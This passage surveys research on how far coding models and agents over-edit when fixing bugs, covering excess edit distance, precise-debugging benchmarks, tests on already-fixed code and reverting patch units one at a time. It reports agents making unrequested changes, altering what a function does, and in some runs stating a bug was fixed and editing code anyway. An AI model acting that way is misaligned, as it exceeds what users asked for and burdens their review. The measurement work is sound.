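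Researchers usually test these methods by combining several developers' commits into one patch. They then use the method to separate the changes and score how closely the resulting groups match the original commits. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, point out that there may be other reasonable ways to divide the patch. The score also doesn't measure whether the program still runs after each commit.

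They illustrate this with a patch that makes three changes. The first adjusts how much the program logs, the second replaces `local` with `sqlite` in a list of storage systems, and the third changes the default storage system from `local` to `sqlite`. If the second and third changes are in separate commits, the program fails after the earlier commit, whichever change it contains, because the default isn't in the list. Those two changes must therefore stay together, but the logging change can be committed separately.

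Jiang and colleagues built a tool, RucTangle, that avoids such breaks. An agent first proposes how to group the changes into commits and what order to apply them in. After applying each commit, the tool checks whether the test software can still find and load the project's tests. If a check fails, the tool tries a different order, then asks the agent to revise the groups, and as a last resort merges neighbouring commits.

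RucTangle was tested on 131 patches written by Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of seven changed files. It divided the median patch into eight commits, and the program remained runnable after every commit in all 131 cases. For four other methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the results contained at least one version that didn't run. A runnable program means that the changes it needs together in order to load stayed together, but it doesn't mean that each commit has a single purpose.

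Untangling has so far worked badly for extracting only the fix from a patch. Luo and colleagues applied Atomizer, an untangling method, to the patches of four agent systems, treating each patch as a mixed commit and keeping only the part that Atomizer identified as the fix. The number of solved tasks fell from 254 to 94 for Agentless, from 333 to 116 for SWE-agent, from 354 to 152 for Moatless and from 359 to 164 for OpenHands. Atomizer had often discarded code that the fix needed, so counting everything it removed as unrequested would have mislabeled necessary code in more than half of the patches that originally solved their tasks.

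## How much do models change when the smallest correct fix is known?

Developer patches don't reliably show how small a fix could be, so some researchers create the bug themselves. They take a program that passes its tests, break a small part of it, check that the tests now fail, and ask a model to repair it. Undoing the original change is certain to work and is usually the smallest fix. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses this design to produce training data, and two other 2026 projects use it to measure over-editing.

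### Excess edit distance

Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They damaged 232 of the solutions in one place and 168 in two, using a fixed list of small alterations such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or changing `True` to `False`. The functions average about ten lines of executable code, and the longest has 34. Undoing the damage never affects more than two lines, and in half of the tasks it means changing a single token (a name, number or symbol in the code).

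Each model received the problem description and the damaged function, followed by the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It had to return the function in one reply, without tools, so the study tests models rather than agents. The word "complete" may have led to some additions.

To compare two versions of a function, Zhu and colleagues ignore comments and formatting and find the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other. They divide it by the number of tokens in the longer version and call the result *d*. If *C* is the damaged function, *G* the original and *M* the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

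$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

An excess of zero means that the model's repair is as small as the reference repair. A second measure, added cognitive complexity, is the repaired function's cognitive complexity score minus the original's. Cognitive complexity describes the structure of code and resembles cyclomatic complexity, but it rises faster when branches or loops are nested.

Suppose `parse_date` already contains the developer's fix, and a researcher damages it by changing `==` to `!=` in the first line of the body:

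```python
def parse_date(text):
    if text != "":
        return None
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The body has 37 tokens, counting every bracket and comma, so the reference repair has a distance of 1/37, or 0.027. A model restores the `==` but also inserts a type guard and a debug log:

```python
    if not isinstance(text, str):
        return None
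    logger.debug(text)
```

These lines add 17 tokens, which brings the body to 54. The model made 18 token edits, so its distance is 18/54, or 0.333, and its excess is 0.306. The guard adds one point of cognitive complexity and the log adds none. If the model had replaced the last two lines with one call to a date library, the function would be shorter but the excess would be even higher, because deleted tokens count as edits too.

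### Results for 50 model configurations

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 configurations, many of them the same model with and without extended reasoning. On average, the configurations repaired 81% of the functions, and their successful repairs had an excess of 0.195. In a function of average length, that is roughly 21 tokens beyond the one or two that needed changing. The average excess fell when the prompt also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible.

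Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the off-by-one function that GPT-5.4 expanded by 60 lines, running each model five times. Among the models whose five answers all passed the tests, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and newer releases did not consistently make smaller changes than the ones they replaced.

Across the full set of tasks, the models that repaired the most functions also tended to rewrite the least. Every configuration that solved at least 87.5% of the tasks had an excess below 0.12, and every one that solved less than 75% had an excess above 0.26. A plausible reason is that each extra change to a nearly correct function is another chance to break it. Still, the pass rate doesn't reliably predict the size of the edits. Mistral Medium and GPT-5.5 (without extended reasoning) both solved about 80% of the tasks, but Mistral Medium's excess was 0.13 and GPT-5.5's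 was 0.30.

A typical repair is closer to the smallest correct fix than the average excess of 0.195 suggests. For a closer analysis, Zhu and colleagues expanded the set to 2,000 damaged functions and collected 8,195 passing repairs from five models. About a third of these were no larger than the reference repair, and half had an excess of at most 0.1. Only 530 repairs (6%) had an excess of 0.5 or more.

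Models rewrote the most when fixing errors in the bounds of a slice, the notation for taking part of a list, with an average excess of 0.353. Errors in list indexing (0.244) and sort order (0.239) came next. Models repaired 87% of the slice errors, so difficulty doesn't explain the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a wrong index can look like a sign of wider problems, such as missing checks on the input. The slice figure may rest on few functions, since only three of the original 400 tasks contain such an error. Inverted conditions led to the largest increase in cognitive complexity, 1.46 points on average.

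### What the largest rewrites contain

GPT-5.5 devised categories for the extra changes and applied them to the 530 largest repairs. A repair could belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of the 530 repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | To correct one check on numeric data, the model also added JSON parsing and handling for other kinds of input |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | The model replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
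| Contract drift | 34.7% | The function wrote its measurements as one list instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | A plot gained extra points, lines, a legend and a grid |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | The model added its own list of common words in case the usual one was unavailable |

The first category, defensive generalization, corresponds to the type guard in `parse_date`. Its share depends partly on which models are in the sample. GPT-5.5, which labelled the repairs, also wrote 213 of the 530. Without those 213, the share of defensive generalization falls to 53% and that of data-flow rewrites rises to 70%.

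Contract drift, a change in what the function returns or does, is probably the most serious category for a user, and even a small edit can cause it. GPT-5.5 found it in 18% of the repairs with an excess between 0 and 0.1. The label is also the least certain, since five models that labelled the same 500 repairs agreed less about contract drift than about any other category.

Not every large repair is over-editing, either: a person who checked 100 of them judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes.

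### Which of the changed lines fixed a bug?

Excess edit distance is a single figure for the whole function, and Zhu and colleagues report it only for repairs that pass. If a function has two bugs and the model fixes only one, the repair fails and is left out of the average. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) instead scores the fix for each bug separately.

The benchmark creates bugs by having language models change one line of a working program to introduce a particular type of defect, such as a missing check or a wrong formula. It keeps a changed program only if it fails the tests. It then combines up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart so that the fixes are unlikely to interfere. The main set, PDB-Single, contains 5,751 buggy programs.

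To score a repair, the grading program takes each bug in turn and looks for the block of the model's changes that corresponds to it. It builds a test version of the program that has the model's change for this bug and the reference fixes for all the others. If this version passes the tests, the model has fixed the bug. The grading program then searches the model's block for the smallest run of consecutive lines that would fix the bug, and credits the model with those lines. The credit is capped at two lines more than the reference fix, which leaves some room for a different but equally good solution. The two scores are

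$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{credited lines}}{\text{lines the model changed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{bugs fixed}}{\text{bugs injected}}$$

A model might change ten lines in a program with two one-line bugs. One line fixes the first bug, and a block of six fixes the second, although two of those six would have been enough. The other three lines rename a variable elsewhere. The model gets credit only for the three lines needed for the fixes, so its precision is 30%, while its recall is 100% and the program passes its tests.

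*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested nine models on PDB-Single, all with instructions to make minimal edits. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Tests passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

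DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests most often but had the second-lowest precision of the nine models. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same pass rate, but about 60% of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex changed earned no credit, compared with less than 30% for Claude.

In two rows, recall is lower than the pass rate, even though a program that passes should have no bugs left. This happens when a model rewrites so much that the grading program cannot match its changes to individual bugs. Low recall can therefore result from extensive rewriting as well as from missed bugs.

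The absolute figures are low partly because *Precise Debugging Benchmark* leaves out 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those included, GPT-5.1-Codex reaches a precision of 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches 78.1%.

A manual check of repairs that passed and fixed every bug, but with imperfect precision, found that 67% changed code that was already correct. Another 14% fixed the bug in a longer way than necessary, 10% added a redundant check and 8% rewrote the whole solution. In the remaining 2%, the model's precision score was lower because it had also fixed a bug in the supposedly correct original.

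In an experiment with 500 of the programs, models had up to three attempts and saw the tests and error messages after each one. They fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code was the most precise of the agents tested, at only about 50%.

The gap between models also appears with larger bugs. A second set, PDB-Wild, has bugs that span several lines. Nearly half of its 484 programs are files from real projects, with a median length of 378 lines. On this set, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the tests in nearly the same share of cases (84% and 85%), but GPT-5.5 had a precision of 61%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

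### When the right change is none

If the code already works, the smallest fix is no change, so researchers don't need to inject a bug or choose a distance measure. Projects produce such cases regularly, because an issue can stay open after someone has fixed the problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* used five correct pull requests. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) created a much larger test, FixedBench, in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they applied the developer patch and then gave agents the original issue as if it were still open. An agent fails if it changes any executable code, but it may add tests, documentation and comments.

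Each of the five models ran in its developer's harness, for a total of four harnesses. The models changed code in 35% to 65% of cases. These conditions were favourable because the agents could run the project and the latest entry in its history was the fix itself. With neither the history nor a working installation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed code in 50% of cases instead of 35%.

*PreciseCoder* (2026) found a similar tendency in three smaller models, which left correct code unchanged in only 31% to 37% of cases before further training.

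Gloaguen and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the issue. The table shows how often the agent changed code that was already fixed.

| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the problem; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

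Telling the agent to reproduce the problem helped only when the instruction also allowed it to stop. This combined instruction didn't noticeably reduce how many real bugs the two models fixed on the ordinary version of the tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unneeded edits to an "action bias", which they think comes from training on tasks that always require a change. The logs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 lend this some support. In about a quarter of the runs that ended in an unneeded edit, the agent had stated that the bug was already fixed and changed the code anyway. According to a model that labelled the logs, 87% of the runs with unneeded edits included a fix for some problem other than the reported one. An earlier pilot by ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich group behind the benchmark, describes such a case. GLM-5 found that an earlier change had resolved the issue, then edited unrelated code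 to fix a bug that did not exist.

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran 150 tasks in which they replaced the developer patch with a failed attempt by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so that the code still needed work. With no added instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 71% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%, compared with 65% and 60.5% when the code was properly fixed. These tasks are harder than average, since GPT-5 nano had failed them, but if the agents simply had an urge to act, they should have edited the unfinished code more often than the fixed code. They seem to have had trouble telling finished work from unfinished work. The instruction that helped most on fixed code raised the two figures to 81% and 94%, a harmful effect that a benchmark made up only of finished tasks would have missed.

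The rates also depend on the setup. In the ETH SRI pilot, which used 235 tasks from two sources, GPT-5.4 mini left code that was already fixed unchanged in 24% of cases. FixedBench treats the developer patch as complete, so an agent that handled a case the developers had missed would fail the task.

### Limits of the controlled design

Most of the evidence on excess edit distance comes from short Python functions that a model returns in full, where rewriting ten lines takes little more effort than copying them with one correction. An agent working in a large project usually edits selected lines in a file, which may make rewriting less likely. Goel and colleagues removed each code unit in turn from agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified and found that only about 11% of the units were unneeded. That figure counts blocks of code rather than tokens or lines, so it doesn't contradict the results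 on short functions, but it is a reason not to assume that agents' patches have an excess edit distance of 0.195.

The type of bug matters too. In a pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, simple operator swaps proved too easy, with leading models scoring at least 90% on both pass rate and precision. Zhu and colleagues found widespread over-editing on similar bugs. The difference may be because the prompts differed, since the benchmark's standard prompt asks for minimal edits.

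Injected bugs may also differ from the ones that programmers make. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* asked experienced programmers to guess whether bugs were natural or injected, in a mix of its own programs and some from DebugBench, a collection it elsewhere describes as synthetic. They were right 55% of the time, close to chance, but because of that mix this is weak evidence about real bugs. Zhu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from bugs in real Java projects, each confined to one method. Qwen3-14B had an excess of 0.105 on these, similar to its 0.123 on the injected Python bugs. However, it repaired only 15% of the Java bugs, compared with 79% of the Python ones, and those it fixed were probably the easier ones.

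Even in a controlled task, reversing the injected bugs isn't always the smallest repair. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models to make minimal edits, 8.5% of the correct repairs on unfamiliar types of bug changed fewer tokens than the reference repair. This could happen if a function has two injected bugs and the tests detect only one of them.

New features and restructuring have no earlier correct version, so nobody knows the smallest change. The smallest change also may not be the best one. If a user asks for `parse_date` to accept "3 March 2026", the shortest patch might replace the word "March" with a number before the existing code runs. That patch would pass a test for that date, but a longer one that handled every month would be closer to what the user wanted.

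## Which parts of a patch could be removed with the task still passing?

Researchers can check which parts of an agent's patch the tests depend on, even without knowing the smallest correct patch.

An early measure of this kind is CanItEdit's ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never run. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates it only for solutions that pass, and averages it over the problems that a model solved at least once. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.47. These figures are probably percentages, because some models average more than 1 and a fraction of lines can't exceed 1. The gap between the two models may be noise, since the standard error for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 0.34.

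The scores are low partly because the published code divides the number of lines the tests don't run by the number of lines in the whole comparison, including unchanged ones. In the `parse_date` patch, only the second line of the type guard counts as excess. By the definition, that is one of the eight changed lines of code, or 12.5%. If the patch were in a 200-line file that the tests otherwise run in full, the published code would give about 0.5%.

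A more basic problem with coverage is that a test can run a line, such as the debug log, without depending on it. Goel and colleagues make this objection to coverage measures in general. They instead remove a piece of the patch and see whether the tests still pass.

### Reverting one unit at a time

The method starts from a patch that passes the task tests.

1. A program compares each file before and after the agent's work and divides the changes into units. Two blocks with no more than one unchanged line between them form a single unit.
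2. It sets aside tests, documentation, configuration, and changes to comments or formatting, which leaves the code units.
3. It restores the original lines of one code unit and keeps the rest of the patch.
4. It runs the task tests on this version. If they fail, the unit is needed. If they pass, the unit is unneeded.
5. It puts the unit back and repeats the process with the next one.

The patch's score is its necessity precision:

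$$\text{necessity precision} = \frac{\text{units whose removal makes the tests fail}}{\text{all units}}$$

Goel and colleagues also run the tests on the complete patch as a control, and exclude the patch if this run fails. They count a unit as needed if, without it, the code can't be parsed or the tests repeatedly hang. This was rare, affecting 61 units on SWE-bench Verified.

The `parse_date` patch has four code units. Without the fix, `parse_date("")` raises an error again and the task test fails. The test still passes without the type guard, the debug log or the renamed variable. One unit in four is needed, so the necessity precision is 0.25.

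The main results cover only code, because removing a new test would almost never change whether a SWE-bench task passes, however useful the test is. Counting every kind of unit lowers the agents' average on SWE-bench Verified from 0.887 to 0.472 and makes a model's score depend mainly on how many tests it writes.

### Delta debugging and 1-minimality

The method comes from delta debugging, a way of finding the cause of a failure by testing different subsets of changes. Zeller (1999) developed it in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* after a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working with his graphical front end. The two releases differed in 178,000 lines. His program applied part of the changes, ran a test, and used the result to decide which part to search next. It found the one change responsible within a few hours.

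The same approach can shrink a file that makes a program crash. In one case, printing a long web page crashed the Mozilla browser. An automated search removed pieces of the page, kept any shorter version that still caused the crash, and tried smaller pieces when no removal worked. Only the tag `<SELECT>` was left, and removing any one of its characters stopped the crash.

The result is called 1-minimal. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) defines a list as 1-minimal if removing any single element makes it lose the property of interest. For the web page, the elements are characters and the property is crashing the browser. For an agent's patch, the elements are units and the property is passing the task tests. A necessity precision of 1 means the patch is 1-minimal. Some early automatic repair programs used delta debugging as a last step to strip irrelevant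 changes and dead code from a patch that already passed its tests.

A 1-minimal patch isn't necessarily the smallest one. Zeller points out in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* that removing two or more elements together might still work even when removing each alone does not. To guarantee finding the smallest working subset, a program would have to try every combination. A patch with ten units has 1,024 combinations, but checking whether it is 1-minimal takes only ten test runs. Neither check would find a shorter fix that the agent didn't write.

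### When single removals mislead

In his work on GDB, Zeller also had to deal with changes that matter only in combination, combinations that don't produce a working program, and large changes in which only a few lines matter. All three can distort the score of an agent's patch.

Two units may do the same job. Suppose a web form passes empty text to `parse_date`, and the agent repairs both the function and the form. If the task test uses the form, it still passes when either repair is removed on its own, so both count as unneeded. But removing both would bring the error back. Such cases appear to be uncommon. When Goel and colleagues removed all the unneeded units of each patch at once, using a stricter definition of "unneeded", 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed.

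The score can also be too high, because one unneeded unit may depend on another. The debug log in `parse_date` needs a `logger` object, which the agent might have to create at the top of the file. The line that creates it would count as needed, because deleting only that line would crash the function when it tries to log. The patch's score would then rise from one out of four to two out of five, even though the agent had added more surplus code. A renamed variable can have the same effect. If it appears in two distant blocks, restoring the old name in only one of them breaks the function, so both blocks count as needed.

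Blocks that mix the fix with unrequested changes may be a bigger problem. The `parse_date` example assumes that the four code changes are far enough apart to form separate units. In a function of four or five lines, they would probably merge into one. Restoring the original lines would then bring back the bug, so the patch would score a perfect 1. GPT-5.4's 60-line rewrite of the off-by-one function would also score 1 if it formed a single block. This may partly explain why agents' patches look much leaner by this measure than models' repairs do by excess edit distance. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* avoids the problem by searching within each block for the smallest run of lines that fixes the bug, but this is possible only because the bugs' locations are known.

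Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded units as an upper limit on the true excess, because the tests may not check code that the developers wanted. But the true excess could also be higher than this share, because the method counts surplus code as needed when it shares a block with the fix or when other surplus code depends on it.

### Agents and developers under the task tests

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all in Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, where most tasks are to add new features and the average patch has about six times as many units. As a baseline, they graded the developers' patches the same way, 470 from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from DeepSWE.

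The table shows the average necessity precision for code. Each model solved a different set of tasks, so the third column compares each model with the developers only on the tasks that model solved.

| Author of the patches | SWE-bench Verified | Difference from developers on the same tasks | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.946 | +0.059 | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.929 | +0.055 | 0.821 |
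| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.912 | +0.045 | 0.866 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.900 | +0.042 | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.889 | +0.025 | 0.749 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | −0.003 | Only one task solved |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.789 | −0.074 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.765 | −0.095 | 0.748 |
| All models | 0.887 | +0.023 | 0.797 |
| Developers | 0.864 | – | 0.785 |

On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers. Four showed no significant difference, and the three Gemini Flash models scored lower. The Gemini models also scored lower than the developers on the 99 fully graded tasks that all 18 models had solved, so a different mix of solved tasks doesn't explain their results.

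The differences between models are larger than the difference between the average model and the developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini's patches contained 1.23 unneeded code units per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude's.

On DeepSWE, the agents' small lead disappears when each model is compared with the developers on the same tasks, leaving an average difference of −0.005. Two models scored significantly lower than the developers and none scored significantly higher. The models' ranking is similar, but not identical, to that on SWE-bench Verified. For instance, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than the developers on SWE-bench Verified, but on DeepSWE it scored below the average of all models on the same tasks.

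Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on how much of a patch the tests check. The developers scored only about 0.5 on SWE-bench Pro, probably because its tests check a smaller part of what they built. The two models that Goel and colleagues graded on SWE-bench Pro scored about 0.6, which was higher than the developers' score there but would have been far below it on SWE-bench Verified.

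### Why 11% and 26% are both correct

The average score of 0.887 means that about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unneeded. But of all 15,191 code units in the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches, 3,987 (26%) were unneeded.

The 11% average is lower than the 26% pooled figure because 56% of the patches have only one code unit. Removing that unit brings back the original bug, so these patches score 1 by definition. Each of them has the same weight as a ten-unit patch in the average, but only a tenth of that patch's weight in the pooled figure.

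For example, the `parse_date` patch and three patches with one code unit each have scores of 0.25, 1, 1 and 1. The mean score is 0.81, so on average, 19% of a patch's code is unneeded. But the four patches have seven code units in total, and three of those, or 43%, are unneeded.

The two figures are closer for DeepSWE patches, which have many more units. On average, 20% of the code in a patch was unneeded. The pooled share was 24%, counting only the units that Goel and colleagues could trace to a particular step of the agent's work.

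The 11% figure is the better guide to what to expect from the patch for a randomly chosen task. A reviewer who works through many patches block by block would find about one code block in four unneeded. The two figures also differ for developers, whose code is 14% unneeded in the average patch and 33% unneeded when all patches are pooled. Comparing the agents' 11% with the developers' 33% would therefore greatly exaggerate the agents' lead.

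Single-unit patches could also distort the comparison between models, but the ranking barely changes when Goel and colleagues leave them out or give longer units more weight. A model that puts its whole fix in one block gets a perfect score whatever the block contains, and single-unit patches make up 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's patches but only 39% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. In patches with at least two code units, agents scored about 0.75 on average and developers 0.73.

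### What the unneeded code does

A unit that the tests don't require may still affect what the program does. To check whether one does, Goel and colleagues used behavioural probes, short scripts that call the changed code on various inputs and print the results. The probes resemble the tests that PatchDiff generates, but they test one unit at a time instead of a whole patch.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the probe scripts. For each unneeded unit, it was given the issue and the lines that would change if the unit were removed, but not the task tests or the developer patch. Goel and colleagues ran the scripts on three versions of the project: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the unit, and one with the developer patch. If the first two versions give different results, the unit changes the program's behaviour. The third version's results show whether the developers' program behaves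 like the version with the unit or the one without it.

To test the type guard in `parse_date`, a probe might pass the number 20261205 instead of text. If the guard returns `None` for anything that isn't text, the full patch returns `None`. Without the guard, the patch raises an error, as the developer patch does, so the guard adds behaviour that the developers' version lacks. Undoing the variable rename or removing the debug log would not change what the function returns.

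Goel and colleagues probed 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code units.

| Result of the probes | Share of units |
|---|---|
| The unit made no difference | 11.5% |
| It made a difference, and the developer patch behaved like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| It made a difference, and the developer patch behaved like the agent's patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| It made a difference, and the developer patch matched neither version | 4.7% |
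| It made a difference, with mixed results across probes | 3.7% |

In total, 89% of the units changed behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on a nearby input, so a reviewer can't assume that unneeded code is harmless. Most of the units that didn't change behaviour were redundant checks.

The second row contains code that the tests don't require but that behaves like the developers' own code, so it would be a mistake to call it over-editing. For example, if the developers had also made `parse_date` accept spaces around the date without writing a test for it, an agent's unit that did the same would belong in this row.

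The third row comes closest to counting unrequested behaviour. Its 1,586 units are about 10% of all the agents' code units, though some may be improvements.

These shares depend on how well the probes work. Goel and colleagues checked the probes on 112 units that the tests had shown to be needed, and the probes detected a change in behaviour every time. But needed units are probably the easiest to detect, because the issue describes what they do. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 388 of the unneeded units and found a change in behaviour for 81% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. When a probe finds no difference, other inputs might still reveal one.

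### A stronger check reverses the comparison

Goel and colleagues call any check that accepts or rejects a version of the code an oracle. The oracle so far has been the task tests, which leave some useful code unchecked, so the researchers built a stronger oracle that combines the tests with the probes. Under this oracle, a unit is needed if the tests fail without it or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer patch. They also tried a more lenient oracle, under which a unit is needed if it changes behaviour at all.

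| A unit is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes the tests fail or removes behaviour that the developer patch has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes the tests fail or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

With the stronger oracle, the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. Twelve models score significantly lower than the developers, and none scores higher. In patches with at least two code units, the agents are 11 points behind.

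The pooled share of unneeded code also falls, from 26% to 18% for agents and from 33% to about 5% for developers. Goel and colleagues say the developers' share falls from 33% to 3%, but the 3% is an average over patches, and that average started at 14%.

The stronger oracle favours the developers because it uses their patch as the standard for both groups. Suppose the developers had added the type guard to `parse_date`. Removing it would change the program's behaviour so that it no longer matched the developer patch, and the guard would count as needed. If only the agent adds the same guard, removing it also changes the behaviour, but the guard counts as unneeded because the version with it doesn't match the developer patch.

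Of the developers' 432 probed units that the tests didn't require, 363 changed behaviour, and the stronger oracle reclassified all 363 as needed. Of the agents' 3,151 units that changed behaviour, it reclassified only 1,263, or 40%. The developers' score is 0.970 under both the stronger and the lenient oracle, as expected if the two rules are equivalent for developers, who lose points only for code that does nothing the probes can detect.

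The lenient oracle applies the same rule to agents and developers, and the agents again score higher, by 0.8 points. Fourteen models score higher than the developers and one scores lower. But the rule gives credit for any extra code that has an effect, including behaviour that nobody wanted, so it can't measure unrequested changes. The result mainly shows that neither group writes much code that has no detectable effect.

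The task tests aren't neutral either. The developers wrote them for their own patch, so the tests should be more likely to check behaviour the developers added than behaviour an agent added. Agents still score slightly higher, so the first row of the table is reasonable evidence that most agents don't write more code beyond what the tests require than developers do.

The reversal still shows that agents often add behaviour that the developers left out, and developers know their project better than an agent that has just opened it. But the comparison includes no estimate of how often two developers would differ on the same issue. A fairer test would grade both the agent's patch and the developer's against a third patch, written independently by another developer on the project. The developers' score would probably fall below 0.970, and the size of the drop would show how much of the agents'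 deficit comes from ordinary differences in judgment.

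## Are the tests and documentation an agent adds unwanted?

Task tests and behavioural probes can grade an agent's program code, but they reveal little about the tests and documentation it adds, which make up most of the surplus in bug fixes. Goel and colleagues define extra edits as test edits that SWE-bench's grading ignores, plus all other units that the task tests don't need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting.

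Which agents seem to add too much depends on whether tests count as overreach. When only code is counted, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have similar necessity precision, 0.929 and 0.887. When every kind of unit is counted, Sonnet 5.5 scores 0.848 and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 0.273, mainly because GPT-6.1 Sol writes far more tests.

On DeepSWE, where most tasks are new features, code makes up 58% of the extra edits, tests 26% and documentation 12%. Agents edited more test units per patch there than on SWE-bench Verified (about three, compared with fewer than two), but tests were a smaller share of the extra edits because agents also wrote much more code.

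### How much habits differ between models

On SWE-bench Verified, 81.5% of the agents' patches edit a test file. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its patches, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 45 of 367. Closely related models can differ too, with Claude Opus 5 editing tests in 43% of its patches and Claude Opus 5.5 in 93%. All of these models ran in Copilot CLI, so the harness doesn't explain the differences.

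Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found a similar spread in a much simpler harness. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking in 97.6%, counting temporary files. When the prompt asked for at least one new test file, GPT-5.2 started writing them in 93.2% of tasks.

Companies that supply harnesses also give models instructions about tests and comments, which users may never see. A prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes the instruction to "add tests when behavior shifts". According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Claude Code's built-in instructions used to tell the model to write no comments by default. A test that surprises the user may therefore result from the harness's instructions.

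### Do the added tests concern the fix?

A simple way to check whether a test is relevant is to look for names from the code that the fix needed, such as the name of a function. Goel and colleagues found such names in 67.2% of test units. The other third may still be relevant. About 10% of all test units only import other code, and 15% edit helper code or shared test setup. A test can also reach the fix indirectly, for example by submitting a web form that calls `parse_date`. Conversely, a test can contain the name `parse_date` but check only ordinary dates, which worked before the fix.

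Agents can also write tests for the unneeded code. Among patches that edit tests and contain unneeded code, 37.8% of the test units refer to names that appear only in the unneeded code. In the `parse_date` patch, such a test might check a helper function that the agent wrote for its type guard. These tests make the unneeded code harder to remove, because removing it makes them fail. In a simulated cleanup by Goel and colleagues, the agents' own tests protected 617 of 2,717 code units that were unneeded even under the stronger oracle.

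Another check is to measure coverage, which shows whether the new tests run any changed lines that the existing tests don't. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' test suites with and without the agent's test changes on 669 merged pull requests that changed both code and tests. In Java, the tests ran an average of 70.5% of the added code lines without the agents' test changes and 86.1% with them. In Python, the average rose from 24.8% to 34.5%. But coverage improved in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

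In many of the Java pull requests, coverage had no room to rise because the existing tests already ran every added line. The Python result looks worse but may exaggerate the problem. Three-quarters of the Python pull requests without a coverage gain contained new tests that did not increase coverage of the agent's own changes. However, across all the Python pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues measured, 58% of the import lines that agents added never ran. An import line usually runs as soon as a test loads the file, so the tests probably never loaded many of these files, or some tests failed to start in the rebuilt projects.

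### Did the test fail before the fix?

A test meant to stop a bug from returning should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Otherwise, it might not detect the bug. Goel and colleagues searched the agents' logs for a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards, and found one for 8.7% of the patches that edit tests.

The figure is low largely because agents usually write tests alongside or after the fix. In 52% of these patches, the agent wrote all of its surviving tests after the last needed change to the code, and in another 31% it wrote the first of them in the same step as that change. GPT-6 Astra wrote at least one test before the fix in 63% of its patches, and in 38% its logs show a test that failed and then passed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures are 8% and 0.5%.

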